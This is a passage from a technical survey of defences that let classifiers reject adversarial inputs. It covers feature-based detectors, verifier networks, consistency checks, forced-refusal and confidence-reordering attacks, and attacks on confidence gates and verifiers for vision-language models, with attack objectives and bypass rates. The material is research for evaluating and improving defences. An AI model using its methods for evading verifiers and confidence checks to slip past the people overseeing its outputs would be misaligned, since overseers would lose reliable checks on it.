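Besides low confidence, a defence can reject inputs based on the network's internal features, a second output trained to judge the first, or whether the answer changes when the input changes slightly. Scores based on these signals may be harder for an attacker to manipulate than confidence. A test can show this only if its attack targets the score the defence uses, and many published tests use attacks that don't.

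### Detectors that read internal features

Two well-known detectors work on activations, the numbers that a network's layers compute from an image. The first uses the Mahalanobis distance between an image's activations f and the average activations μ of the nearest class:

d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

The covariance matrix Σ describes how the training images vary. A deviation of 2 gives a distance of 1 in a direction where the standard deviation is 2, but a distance of 4 where it is 0.5.

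The second detector estimates local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which describes how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If r₁ to rₖ are the distances from an image's activations to its k nearest neighbours, in increasing order, the estimate is

LID = −[ (1/k) Σᵢ ln(rᵢ / rₖ) ]⁻¹

Neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4 give an LID of 1.4, while neighbours at 3, 3.5 and 4 give 7.1. The detector treats high values as suspicious, on the theory that adversarial examples lie off the surface where clean images cluster.

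In the CCAT study, the confidence-thresholded error on CIFAR-10 was 99.0% for LID and 94.1% for Mahalanobis distance, barely better than the 100% for an undefended network. The errors were this high even though Stutz and colleagues did not aim their attacks at either detector and used the detectors' scores only to rank the finished results. LID also fails when the attack's confidence varies from image to image, as in the mixed test in *ML-LOO*.

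Attacking the detector directly leaves even less protection. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) attacked several detectors on normally trained networks by optimising each detector's own score. They measured the bypass rate, which is the share of successful adversarial examples that the detector accepts. On CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 8/255, the bypass rate was 100% for a simplified Mahalanobis detector that ignores correlations between activations and 99.4% for a plain confidence threshold, so using internal features gave no advantage over using the output.

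LID looks much better on an adversarially trained network, but mostly because the network itself is more robust. In a CIFAR-10 comparison by Pang and colleagues, 54.9% of the answers that LID accepted under attack were correct, compared with 57.3% for a confidence threshold. Both rules rejected at most 5% of correct answers. A similar network with no rejection rule classified 53.6% of images correctly under a shorter attack. These attacks targeted only the classifier, so the results are optimistic for both rules.

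### Two detection scores broken in 2020

Two of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented in 2020 tested how the model responds to small changes in an input. *The Odds are Odd* (2019) adds random noise to an image and checks whether the logits shift as they typically do for clean images in the predicted class. Tramèr and colleagues altered an image until its logits resembled those of a clean image from another class, which the detector was built to accept. They did not need to optimise the detector's test statistic directly.

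*A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (2019) combines two tests. It rejects an image if random noise changes the network's output too much. It also rejects an image if a short attack can't easily change its class, because clean images usually have adversarial examples close by. An adversarial example near the decision boundary should fail the first test, and one far beyond it should fail the second. But clean images pass both tests, so it is possible to satisfy both at once, and Tramèr and colleagues found adversarial examples that did.

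### Rectified confidence

The best score for refusing wrong answers would be the probability the network gives the true class. Pang and colleagues measured how much it would help an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network under a ten-step PGD attack. Without refusals, 53.6% of the answers were right. With a threshold that kept 95% of the right answers, accuracy on accepted images rose to 57.2% with confidence as the score and to 88.8% with true-class probability.

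The true class is unknown when a classifier is deployed, so rectified confidence estimates the true class's probability by multiplying the classifier's confidence by the auxiliary output A(x). Ideally, A(x) equals the true-class probability divided by the largest class probability. If an altered image of a cat gets 0.70 for "dog" and 0.20 for "cat", A(x) should be about 0.29, which lowers the score to 0.20. When the prediction is correct, A(x) should be 1.

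If A is accurate enough, a threshold on confidence and another on rectified confidence together separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose A is always within 0.1 of its ideal value, and the classifier first refuses every input with a confidence of 0.556 or less. Among the remaining inputs, all right answers then have a rectified confidence above one half, and all wrong answers are below it. But A has to be accurate on the attacked image, and an attacker can search for images where it is not. In one of the paper's tests, only about half of the adversarial examples benefited from the separation.

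The designers attacked their score directly, using five objectives that each combined fooling the classifier with raising the rectified confidence or making the auxiliary output inaccurate. They ran each attack for 500 steps from ten starting points. Rectified confidence still did better than the rejection methods they compared it with.

They also looked for the smallest successful change to each CIFAR-10 image. Fooling the classifier alone took an average L2 change of 0.87, and fooling both the classifier and the rejection rule took 3.28. The second figure overstates the difficulty of a realistic attack because they required the adversarial example to score above the median training image, whereas a rule that keeps 95% of the right answers has a much lower threshold.

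The results also depended heavily on the attack. With rectified confidence, accuracy on accepted CIFAR-10 images was 58.2% under a 100-step PGD attack but 84.3% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack returns the unaltered image when it fails, which makes its failures easy to distinguish from its successes. Testing with AutoAttack alone would therefore have greatly overestimated the defence.

### A trained rejection class

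Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2021) give the network an extra output class for refusal, as Laidlaw and Feizi did with their abstain class. They adapted training methods that compute provable limits on what an attacker can achieve, so that a network can meet the requirement by either answering correctly or refusing. The network can then learn to refuse inputs for which no reliable answer is possible.

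Chen and colleagues attacked both this defence and rectified confidence, using the objectives described earlier, which target each defence's rule for accepting an input. They had developed neither defence, although they were comparing both with a rival method.

### Refusing where the prediction changes nearby

That competing method was consistency-based rejection, which rejects an input if a short PGD search around it changes the predicted class. On CIFAR-10, the search could change each pixel value by up to 0.0055, or about 1.4 brightness levels. Chen and colleagues chose this radius so that the classifier would reject about 5% of the clean images it classifies correctly.

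If the defence's search finds every nearby change of class, the rule rejects any altered image within 0.0055 of the decision boundary, because the search can cross back over it. An attacker with a budget of 0.0314 therefore has only 0.0259 left to reach the boundary. The table gives the robust error with detection, in per cent, under attacks adapted to each defence.

| Rejection rule | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 16/255 | SVHN, ε = 8/255 | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | MNIST, ε = 0.4 |
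|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | 50.0 | 89.5 | 53.9 | 8.4 | 100.0 |
| Rectified confidence | 51.2 | 88.7 | 55.2 | 8.8 | 100.0 |
| Trained rejection class | 53.3 | 90.5 | 66.2 | 13.5 | 100.0 |
| Consistency | 43.3 | 82.9 | 44.2 | 3.9 | 9.6 |

The first and last rows use networks with standard adversarial training. All the defences were trained on the smaller budget for each dataset, so attacks at the larger budgets were not part of training.

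Rectified confidence shows no advantage here over an ordinary confidence threshold. On CIFAR-10 at the smaller budget, the two methods differ by only 12 images out of 1,000, too few to rank them. The result still does not support the improvement that rectified confidence's designers reported under their own attacks.

The network with the rejection class did worse than the confidence threshold in every column except the last, where both failed completely. It apparently rejected few inputs. Its error on CIFAR-10 stayed at 53.3% under every penalty that Chen and colleagues set for rejections. If attackers could often have made it reject inputs, penalising those rejections would have raised its error.

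Consistency-based rejection had the lowest error in every column. The gap was most striking on MNIST at a budget of 0.4, where the other three methods failed on every image. The radius there was 0.1, so an attacker had about 0.3 left to reach the boundary, which is the budget the network was trained on. On CIFAR-10 the radius was smaller relative to the budget, and the gain was smaller too. The result was similar with TRADES, another form of adversarial training, where consistency-based rejection lowered the error from 50.0% to 42.9%.

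These favourable figures come from the designers' own attack. It optimised against the actual rule but used an approximate gradient, and a better approximation might find more errors. The rule also requires ten rounds of gradient computation per image, whereas a confidence threshold requires none.

### A margin test that reduces to a consistency check

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, start from the margin, which is the highest logit minus the second highest. A network's Lipschitz constant limits how fast its logits can change as the input changes. Suppose this means that an attack within the budget can shift the margin by at most 2, and "cat" leads by 0.5 on a clean photograph. The attack must first erase that 0.5 lead, so it can put a wrong class ahead by at most 1.5. Refusing every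 input with a margin below 2 would therefore stop all successful attacks within the budget.

Useful Lipschitz constants are not available for most ordinary networks, so the practical detectors estimate one for each input. The simpler detector runs a ten-step gradient search from the received image z, within an L2 distance of ε, and stops at a point z′. Let q(z) and q(z′) be the margins at the two points of the class predicted for z. The estimated limit turns out to be q(z) − q(z′), and the detector refuses the input if

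q(z) + q(z′) ≤ q(z) − q(z′)

This is the same as q(z′) ≤ 0. The estimated Lipschitz constant no longer appears in the condition, so the detector is a consistency check that refuses an input exactly when its own search reaches a point where the predicted class no longer leads. It differs from the method of Chen and colleagues mainly in the radius, which here equals the attacker's whole budget. A second detector also searches for a nearby point with a high margin, but it too refuses whenever the first search changes the class.

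The large radius explains why the method catches attacks and why it refuses so many clean images. After a successful attack, the original image lies within ε of the altered one and has a different predicted class, so a perfect search would always find another class. But the detector also refuses every clean image for which its search finds another class within ε. On CIFAR-10, the simpler detector caught all the adversarial examples in the main tests but refused 29.5% of clean images at an L2 budget of 0.1 and 92.7% at 0.5. Changing every value in the image by 2.3 brightness levels would be an L2 change of 0.5. Robust error with detection counts refused clean images as errors, so at that budget it would be at least 92.7% even if no attack got through.

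Zhang and colleagues' adaptive test used 100 steps to maximise the margin of a wrong class within the budget. No attack got past both the classifier and the detector on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, at most 2.8% got past the simpler detector and 0.9% past the other. With ResNet-50, a standard network, the simpler detector refused 9.0% of clean ImageNet images at a budget of 0.1 and 54.8% at a budget of 1.0.

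This attack raised the margin at z, before the defender's search, but the rejection rule depends on the margin at z′, after the search. An image with a smaller margin at z may resist the search better than one with a larger margin. A direct attack would raise the margin at both points and look for images where the defender's ten-step search gets stuck. Gradient masking normally hides a defence's weaknesses, but here it would help the attacker by making the defender's search fail.

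Low evasion under Zhang and colleagues' attack is encouraging, but they ran these tests themselves, so the evidence is not yet independent. The second detector gained most from a classifier that was already harder to fool. On an adversarially trained network, it refused 32.2% of clean CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 0.5, down from 93.6%, and still caught at least 99% of the attacks.

### A second network as a verifier

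The defence in *Learning to Verify* leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a second network, the verifier. The classifier picks a class, and the system refuses to answer if the verifier gives that class too low a probability. If the classifier labels an altered image of a cat "dog" but the verifier gives "dog" a probability of only 0.05, the system will probably refuse. A separate threshold for each predicted class keeps the refusal rate on clean images near 5%.

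The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier and then trains on images that attack both networks together. For each training image, a seven-step PGD search tries to

1. make the classifier predict a chosen wrong class,
2. make the verifier lose the true class, and
3. make the classifier's internal activations resemble those of clean images in the wrong class.

The third aim uses "signatures", sets of up to 256 activations that best distinguish real members of a class from adversarial examples targeted at that class. The verifier is trained to predict the true class of the resulting images, so it is an adversarially trained classifier that checks the predictions of a normally trained one.

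Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked the classifier and the verifier together, optimising the actual rejection score. The table gives bypass rates in per cent for an L∞ budget of 8/255 and an L2 budget of 3.0.

| Dataset | PGD, L∞ | Auto-PGD, L∞ | Carlini and Wagner's attack, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57.2 | 57.5 | 95.6 |
| SVHN | 56.9 | 56.8 | 94.5 |
| STL-10 | 51.3 | 51.2 | 37.6 |

The L∞ results are far better than those of the confidence and feature detectors, which failed almost completely under direct attack. But those detectors had no adversarially trained component, so the comparison mostly shows the value of adversarial training. When the designers removed the adversarial part of the verifier's training, the bypass rate on CIFAR-10 rose to 99.8%. When they removed the signatures instead, the rate fell from 57.2% to 51.1%. The signatures improved the verifier's accuracy on clean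 images but did not make the system harder to attack.

A rough conversion allows a comparison with the rejection rules that Chen and colleagues tested. The classifier misclassified about 7% of clean CIFAR-10 images, and nearly every attack on the rest fooled it. If 57% of those attacks also passed the verifier, the robust error with detection would be at least 58%, compared with 50.0% for an adversarially trained network with a confidence threshold. The gap is only approximate because the networks and attacks differ. However, each attack on the verifier aimed at one preselected wrong class, and an attacker free to choose any of the nine wrong classes would do at least as well.

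Protection nearly disappeared under L2 attacks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, perhaps partly because the attack budget was large. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of about 1.7, so a budget of 3.0 allows much larger changes than any in training. The same change to a 96-by-96-pixel STL-10 image has a norm of 5.2. The L2 attack was therefore relatively weaker on STL-10, which may explain why the verifier did better there. The results for one norm did not carry over to the other. All these figures come from the designers' own tests.

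### Evidence in place of softmax confidence

Evidential learning replaces softmax probabilities with a separate amount of evidence eₖ for each class, which can be zero or any positive number. With K classes and total S = Σⱼ (eⱼ + 1), the probability of class k and the uncertainty u are

pₖ = (eₖ + 1) / S and u = K / S

With six classes and no evidence for any of them, S is 6 and the uncertainty is 1. If the evidence adds up to 54, S is 60 and the uncertainty is 0.1. A system can refuse inputs whose uncertainty is above a threshold. Softmax cannot distinguish little evidence from a lot, because it gives the same probabilities when every logit rises by the same amount.

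*AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) uses an evidential classifier as the last of three stages. The first is a network that classifies each image as clean or as one of five kinds of attack. The second makes ten copies of each image with random alterations such as flips, blur and brightness changes, and measures how much that network's predictions and internal features vary among them. The third turns five such measurements into evidence for the same six categories. The paper describes this last stage as trained only on clean images, so it is unclear how it learned to recognise the five attacks.

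On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the area under the ROC curve for separating clean from attacked images ranged from 88.3% for geometric changes to 96.1% for a single-step gradient attack. The area was 86.5% for a combination of PGD and geometric changes that had not appeared in training. For attacks made on other networks, it ranged from 88.2% to 91.2%.

None of these attacks optimised AEGIS's uncertainty or its evidence for "clean". Boughdiri and colleagues assume an attacker with full access to the target model, but in their reported tests the attacker uses that access only to fool a classifier. A direct attack would raise the evidence for "clean" while keeping the wrong answer, and would average its gradients over many random alterations so that the result stays stable under all of them. The designers acknowledge that adaptive attacks remain a risk. Their results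 include no outside test, so the figures only show how well AEGIS detects attacks that don't try to evade it. They report that the first stage wrongly rejected 3.8% of clean images at its chosen threshold, but they give no such figure for the whole system, and it can't be calculated from an area under the curve.

### A confidence check for text classifiers

For text classifiers, *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) uses confidence to correct another detector's false alarms. Rusert's RedHerring attack causes these by inserting words that make a detector report an attack although the classifier still gives the right answer, so that human moderators stop trusting the detector. One of the detectors he tested, FGWS, replaces rare words with common synonyms and reports an attack if the classifier's confidence in its original answer falls by more than 0.05. On AG News, a set of news texts in four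 topics, FGWS wrongly flagged all but 34.9% of the RedHerring texts.

Retraining a detector on such texts helped little. For a different detector, on film reviews classified by the RoBERTa model, accuracy under a fresh RedHerring attack rose only from 11.0% to 16.4%. The confidence check requires no retraining. It accepts an alarm only when the classifier's confidence is below a limit C, on the assumption that an attack which changes the classifier's answer usually leaves it unsure.

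With C at about 0.9, FGWS's accuracy on RedHerring texts rose from 34.9% to 82.6%. Its detection of texts altered by PWWS, an attack that replaces words to change the classifier's answer, fell from 96.8% to 88.9%. Rusert ran these tests himself, on texts that the two attacks had already altered, so neither attack had optimised against the check.

The check lets an attacker get past the detector by seeking confident errors. PWWS is designed only to change the answer, so many of its texts may have confidence below 0.9. An attacker who keeps replacing words until confidence in the wrong class passes 0.9 no longer has to evade FGWS, because the system ignores its alarm. Whether such texts can keep their meaning would have to be tested, but the 7.9 points of detection lost against PWWS show that some of its texts already had enough confidence.

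## Can an attacker do harm by moving confidence alone?

The attacks described so far produce a wrong answer that the classifier accepts. An attacker can also do harm by changing the classifier's confidence without changing its answer. Lowering the confidence can make the classifier reject a correct answer, and raising it can make the classifier accept a wrong answer it was already giving.

### Forcing a refusal

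Chen and colleagues force refusals by searching for the allowed change that makes the largest class probability as small as possible:

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ αε of −ln( max over k of pₖ(x + δ) )

The attacker maximises the negative log of the confidence, which is 0.17 for the unaltered cat photograph, where the confidence is 0.84. With three classes, this value peaks at ln 3, or 1.10, when all are equally probable. At τ = 0.6, the classifier refuses to answer once the value passes −ln 0.6, or 0.51. The attacker doesn't need to know the true class. Which class ends up most probable doesn't matter either, because the user never sees the answer.

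The largest probability is awkward to minimise when the top classes are nearly tied. If cat is slightly ahead of dog, a step that lowers cat's probability puts dog in the lead, and the next step has to lower dog's. Chen and colleagues therefore replace the largest logit with (1/100) ln Σₖ exp(100 zₖ), which is almost equal to it. Minimising this expression lowers all the leading classes together when they are nearly level.

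Attacks on other defences need different objectives. If the defence has a trained rejection class, the attacker raises the probability of that class. If it uses rectified confidence, the attacker lowers the product of A(x) and the confidence. If it uses consistency-based rejection, the attacker can, for example, look for a point where some class is probable before the defence's own search and improbable after it.

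CCAT was very easy to push into refusing. On MNIST with a budget of 0.4, it refused 99.3% of test points under some perturbation no larger than 0.02 (about five of 256 brightness levels), but it refused very few clean images. The table gives the total robust loss, which penalises refusals. A refusal counts as a full error if the perturbation is no larger than a stated share of the budget. The table uses a budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on the other datasets.

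| Dataset | Defence | Clean images only | Up to 1% | Up to 5% | Up to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | CCAT | 0.168 | 0.172 | 0.926 | 1.000 |
| MNIST | Adversarial training, confidence threshold | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.085 | 0.086 |
| SVHN | CCAT | 0.547 | 0.629 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | Adversarial training, confidence threshold | 0.539 | 0.539 | 0.539 | 0.540 |
| CIFAR-10 | CCAT | 0.723 | 0.729 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
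| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training, confidence threshold | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.501 |

A loss of 1.000 means the attacker could cause either an accepted error or a refusal on every test image. CCAT's training targets largely explain this. With ten classes and ρ = 10, the target for the true class falls below 0.6 once a change uses about 6% of the budget. At a threshold of 0.6, a network that matched its targets perfectly would therefore refuse almost any image an attacker altered by that much. Adversarial training instead targets full confidence in the right class, so small changes hardly ever cause a new refusal.

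On SVHN and CIFAR-10, 5% of the budget is less than half a brightness level, which is too small a change for an ordinary image file to store. The smallest change it can store, one level, already lowers CCAT's target for the true class to about a third. Forced refusal would therefore probably survive rounding to whole levels, but the experiment doesn't test this. Rounding isn't a problem on MNIST, where 0.02 is several levels.

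An attacker can also force consistency-based rejection to refuse inputs, but this takes larger changes. On MNIST, with an adversarially trained network, the defence's loss was 0.043 when refusals counted against it only for changes of up to 20% of the budget. But when refusals counted across the whole budget, one attack caused an accepted error or a refusal on all but 12.3% of test images.

### When is a refusal safe?

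The case for counting refusal as safe is that a wrong answer can do harm before anyone notices it, whereas the system can respond to a refusal by doing something else. Suppose a phone unlocks by recognising its owner's face. Accepting a stranger is a serious failure, while refusing to decide only means asking for a passcode. A stranger who alters a photograph so that the phone refuses it gains nothing. Here robust error with detection, which doesn't count refusals of altered images as errors, measures roughly what the owner cares about.

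The case against treating refusals as harmless is strongest when an attacker can force them on other people and no alternative is ready in time. The altered speed-limit sign is an example, since a sticker affects every car that passes and a person may have only seconds to take over. Even here, a refusal may be better than reading 60 as 100, and Chen and colleagues themselves note that abstaining is often much safer for a self-driving car than a wrong decision. That justifies penalising a refusal less than an error, but some penalty should remain.

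The number of refusals matters too. Suppose a hospital's classifier reads 10,000 scans a day and refuses 2%, leaving doctors 200 to review. An attacker who can alter a third of the scans and force a refusal on each would leave them more than 3,000. Passing refused inputs to people is safe only while there are enough people to review them, and the attacker may be able to control how many inputs are refused. CCAT could therefore suit the phone but be a poor choice for the car or the hospital.

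### Reversing the order of right and wrong answers

Forced refusal does not depend on the predicted class, but other attacks keep that class fixed and both raise and lower confidence. The table shows five predictions before and after an attack that keeps the class fixed, with τ = 0.7.

| Prediction | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|
| right | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| right | 0.90 | 0.60 |
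| right | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| right | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| wrong | 0.55 | 0.85 |

Before the attack, the classifier accepts its four correct answers and rejects its one wrong answer. After the attack, it accepts only the wrong answer. Its accuracy without a threshold is 80% both times.

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) introduced an attack of this kind, called ACE, in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*. ACE treats each image as follows.

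1. Compute the gradient of the confidence in the predicted class with respect to the image.
2. Move every value by a fixed amount, in the direction that lowers confidence if the prediction is right and raises it if the prediction is wrong.
3. If the predicted class has changed, go back to the original image and try a smaller amount. If no amount works within the allowed number of tries, leave the image unaltered.

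An attacker without access to the network's internals can compute the gradient on a group of other networks and query the real one only for its predicted class. The changes to the image can be smaller than in ordinary attacks because the image doesn't have to cross a decision boundary. The attack can also succeed partially, since giving one wrong answer more confidence than one right answer makes the ranking by confidence worse.

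ACE worked against ordinary softmax confidence and three other confidence scores. One averages the outputs of several networks, and another averages the outputs of several randomised runs of one network. The third comes from SelectiveNet, which has a separate output trained to indicate when the network should refuse to predict. Attacking that output did less damage than attacking SelectiveNet's softmax confidence.

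Under the strongest attack on EfficientNet, a standard ImageNet classifier, about 20% of the most confident predictions were wrong. In one example, the network was more confident that a pair of binoculars was a tank than that a real tank was one. In the worst possible case, every wrong answer would have higher confidence than every right one. A network that is wrong on 22% of images would then give only wrong answers if its threshold accepted the most confident 22% of inputs.

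Galil and El-Yaniv give the example of a lender that grants loans only to the applicants its model is most confident will repay. An attacker who wants to bankrupt the lender raises the model's confidence in applicants it wrongly expects to repay. They argue that a lender monitoring the model's accuracy would not notice, because accuracy over all applicants stays the same. But accuracy among those who receive loans would fall, so a lender that tracked defaults would eventually notice. The attacker must also know which predictions are wrong, which Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge is a weakness for large-scale attacks.

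How an evaluation counts errors determines whether its measured error rises under such an attack. Robust error with detection cannot rise when the predicted class stays fixed. It already counts a wrong answer that the classifier refuses on the clean image, so getting that answer accepted adds nothing, and it doesn't count right answers that the attack causes the classifier to refuse. In the five-image example, it is 20% before and after the attack. Confidence-thresholded error rises from zero to 20%, because it counts the wrong answer once the attack raises its confidence above the threshold. Neither measure shows that the user now receives no right answers.

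### Attacks on calibration

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers given with a confidence of 0.8 are right. Expected calibration error is computed by grouping predictions into bins by confidence, then averaging the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each.

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, tested four ways of increasing this error without changing any predicted class. Their main attacks are black-box, using only the probabilities the network returns. Each attack makes a random change to the image and keeps it if confidence moves in the intended direction and the predicted class stays the same. The results below are for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, where accuracy was 88.1%.

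| Attack | Effect sought | Average confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.916 | 0.052 |
| Underconfidence | lower every confidence | 0.465 | 0.540 |
| Overconfidence | raise every confidence | 0.996 | 0.124 |
| Maximum miscalibration | lower it on right answers, raise it on wrong ones | 0.502 | 0.606 |
| Random confidence | move each image to a random confidence | 0.514 | 0.558 |

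The overconfidence attack is more harmful than it looks for a system with a confidence threshold. It looks mild because most answers were right, so high confidence usually matched them. But the average confidence was 0.996, which means at most 4% of predictions could have been below 0.9. Since about 12% of predictions were wrong, at least two thirds of the wrong answers had a confidence of 0.9 or more.

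In theory, maximum miscalibration could bring the calibration error to 0.99 on this network. Obadinma and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the limited number of attack steps, but their objective probably contributes. To lower confidence, they minimise the gap between the probabilities of the predicted class and the runner-up, and stop when it is below 0.01. An output of 0.500 for cat and 0.495 for dog meets that condition, but a classifier with a confidence threshold of 0.40, like CCAT on CIFAR-10, would still accept it. An attacker could lower confidence further by minimising the largest probability, which can keep falling after two classes are level.

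Lowering confidence also took fewer queries than raising it. For ResNet-50 predictions with confidence near 0.90, lowering confidence by ten points took 8.5 queries on average, and raising it towards 1 took 36.5. For a Vision Transformer, a newer type of network, the averages were 20 and 884. The shape of softmax may explain some of the difference. With two classes, lowering confidence from 0.90 to 0.80 means reducing the gap between the logits by 0.8, while raising it to 0.99 means increasing the gap by 2.4. Forcing refusals may therefore take fewer queries than getting existing errors accepted.

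Detectors built for ordinary adversarial examples were worse at detecting these attacks. On CIFAR-100, the detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality had an area under the ROC curve of 90.1% against the original black-box attack but only 54.2%, close to chance, against its underconfidence version. The Mahalanobis detector's score fell less, from 99.8% to 90.2%.

Obadinma and colleagues also compared defences under maximum miscalibration. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-50, adversarial training left a calibration error of 0.431 and reduced accuracy to 79.0%. Their own method, compression scaling, left a lower error of 0.218. It raises low confidences into a narrower, higher range, on the assumption that a good classifier is usually right and that attacks mostly lower its confidence.

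A lower calibration error doesn't necessarily help a classifier that rejects answers below a confidence threshold, though. A classifier that is right 88% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.88 has no calibration error, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. If compression scaling keeps the confidences in the same order, a threshold adjusted to the new scale accepts the same answers as before, including wrong ones whose confidence the attacker raised.

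### Right answers with very low confidence

Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, look for changes that leave a right answer in place with as little confidence as possible. Their attack minimises

−ln p_y − λ · (1/K) Σₖ ln pₖ

The first term keeps the true class y probable, and the second pulls all the probabilities towards 1/K. (λ is a fixed weight here, unlike in CCAT.) With λ = 5 and ten classes, the minimum gives the true class a probability of 0.25 and each of the others 0.083, so the answer stays right while its confidence falls far below most thresholds. A larger λ lowers the confidence further but also shrinks the true class's lead, so more answers change.

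In one ImageNet example, a network correctly classified a Samoyed with 40.1% confidence. A perturbation of at most 0.03 left the classification unchanged but reduced its confidence to 2.3%. An ordinary adversarial attack under the same limit made the network classify the dog as an Eskimo dog with 76% confidence.

Cheng and colleagues propose training on these underconfident images with their correct labels. This conflicts with CCAT, which teaches near-uniform probabilities on images altered by similar amounts. To prevent forced refusals, a designer must make the network confident close to each clean image, which leaves less room to make it unsure about adversarial examples. It is less clear how well the training works, because the paper is an unfinished draft, and its tables comparing the attack with Obadinma and colleagues' underconfidence attack contain no results.

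### Confidence gates on vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about images in free text. Some systems add a confidence gate, which accepts the model's answer if a confidence score is high enough and otherwise passes the question to a person. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (August 2026), Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues attacked such scores in four models with 2 to 12 billion parameters.

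The attacker can change only the image, by at most 8/255 per pixel value, and must leave every character of the model's answer unchanged. The attacker has full access to the answering model, including its gradients. After each attack, the experimenters saved the image in 8-bit format and generated the answer again to check that it had not changed.

The study used four models and three sets of questions, with 1,000 questions for each model and set, half of which the model answered correctly. It tested seven confidence scores, including the probability of the answer's words, classifiers trained on the model's internal activations, and a measure of how stable the answer is when those activations change slightly. The study calls each of the 84 combinations of model, question set and score a profile.

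The area under the ROC curve measures how well each profile's score ranked right answers above wrong ones. Before the attack, the median over the seven scores was between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the model and question set. When the attacker knew which answers were correct, 83 of the 84 profiles fell below chance (0.5), and the medians fell to 0.09 or less. The remaining profile ended at 0.520, too close to chance to count as clearly surviving the attack.

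Low values here are worse than a useless score, because the gate then accepts wrong answers more readily than right ones. One gate's threshold let through 10% of wrong answers on clean images. After an attack aimed at a different score, the gate admitted up to 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. In one combination of model and question set, the accuracy of accepted answers fell from 74.4% to 18.2%, although half of all answers were right. After Khanmohammadi and colleagues adjusted for how often each model is normally wrong, the gate was less accurate than accepting every answer in 8 of the 12 combinations, and in all 12 when the attack targeted the gate itself.

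An attacker who doesn't know which answers are correct can use the model's own confidence as a guide, lowering it where it is high and raising it where it is low. This removes the need for true labels, which limited ACE. The effect was weaker, with areas between 0.26 and 0.46, but the ranking was still below chance. The study shows this for only two of the seven scores. The attack should work better where the score was more informative to begin with, because high confidence is then a better sign that an answer is right.

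Keeping the answer identical fixes only which word is most probable at each position, so the other words' probabilities can still change. To test how much the attack depended on those changes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues limited the shift in the whole distribution at each position to 0.2 nats of KL divergence, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ. For one of the classifiers that read internal activations, 62% of the effect remained on average. At a tighter limit of 0.05 nats, 36% remained. A score can therefore change a lot even when the model's visible behaviour hardly changes.

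They also tried to train classifiers on the internal activations to withstand the attack. In one case, a lightly protected classifier had an area of 0.865 on clean images and 0.061 under attack. The strongest protection they achieved in that case raised the area under attack to only 0.385 and lowered the area on clean images to 0.629. The model stayed fixed in these experiments, so the result doesn't rule out that training the whole model for robustness would work. None of the four models had CCAT-style training, so the study is evidence about ordinary confidence gates and not about that defence.

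The attack was less effective on long answers. With answers of roughly 25 to 100 words or word pieces, two kinds of internal classifier stayed above chance on two of the four models, scoring 0.58 to 0.62. The score based on word probabilities failed on all four. The attack also needs a new search for every image, and its perturbations transfer poorly to other models. Strongly compressing the image before it reaches the model cut the range over which the attacker could move the scores by between a quarter and two thirds.

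### Moving the check to a second model

If an attacker can control every score inside the answering model, a designer might use a separate model, called a verifier, to judge the answer. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested twelve pairs of answering model and verifier, and gave the attacker increasing access to the verifier.

| Attacker's access to the verifier | Average area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|
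| No attack | 0.655 |
| None, attack aimed at the answering model | 0.571 |
| Accept or reject decisions | 0.601 |
| Numerical scores | 0.480 |
| Gradients | 0.287 |

When the attacker could not access the verifier, the verifier stayed above chance, while internal scores on the same images were near 0.05. But it lost more than half of its already small advantage over random ranking. The figure was slightly higher for an attacker who sees decisions, but that attacker could still submit the images made without them. The difference therefore shows only that the search using decisions was not a stronger attack, not that this access helps the defence.

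The answers that an attacker with query access could not flip were mostly those the verifier had been most certain about before the attack. For the strongest pair, their scores were on average 0.335 from the decision threshold, compared with 0.047 for the answers that flipped. A more accurate and decisive verifier may therefore leave a query attacker fewer answers to flip. Attacks with gradient access were the strongest in ten of the twelve pairs, so the protection also depends on keeping the verifier's parameters secret, whereas white-box testing of defences assumes that the attacker knows them.

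## What does theory say about how well rejection can work?

Every error rate so far depends on the attacks that someone ran, but mathematical arguments can go further. They can relate the robustness of a classifier that may reject inputs to that of one that must always answer, which helps in judging whether a claim is plausible. They can also prove that no attack within the budget will produce a confident error on a given input.

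### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr proved that, if computing time doesn't matter, refusing a suspicious input is easier than classifying it correctly by only a factor of two in the budget. He starts from a detector, meaning any classifier with an option to refuse, whose robust error with detection is β at distance ε. From it he builds a classifier that always answers and has a standard robust error of at most β at distance ε/2. The new classifier treats a received input x̂ as follows.

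1. Run the detector on x̂. If the detector accepts, give its answer.
2. If the detector refuses, search the inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and give the answer for that input.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

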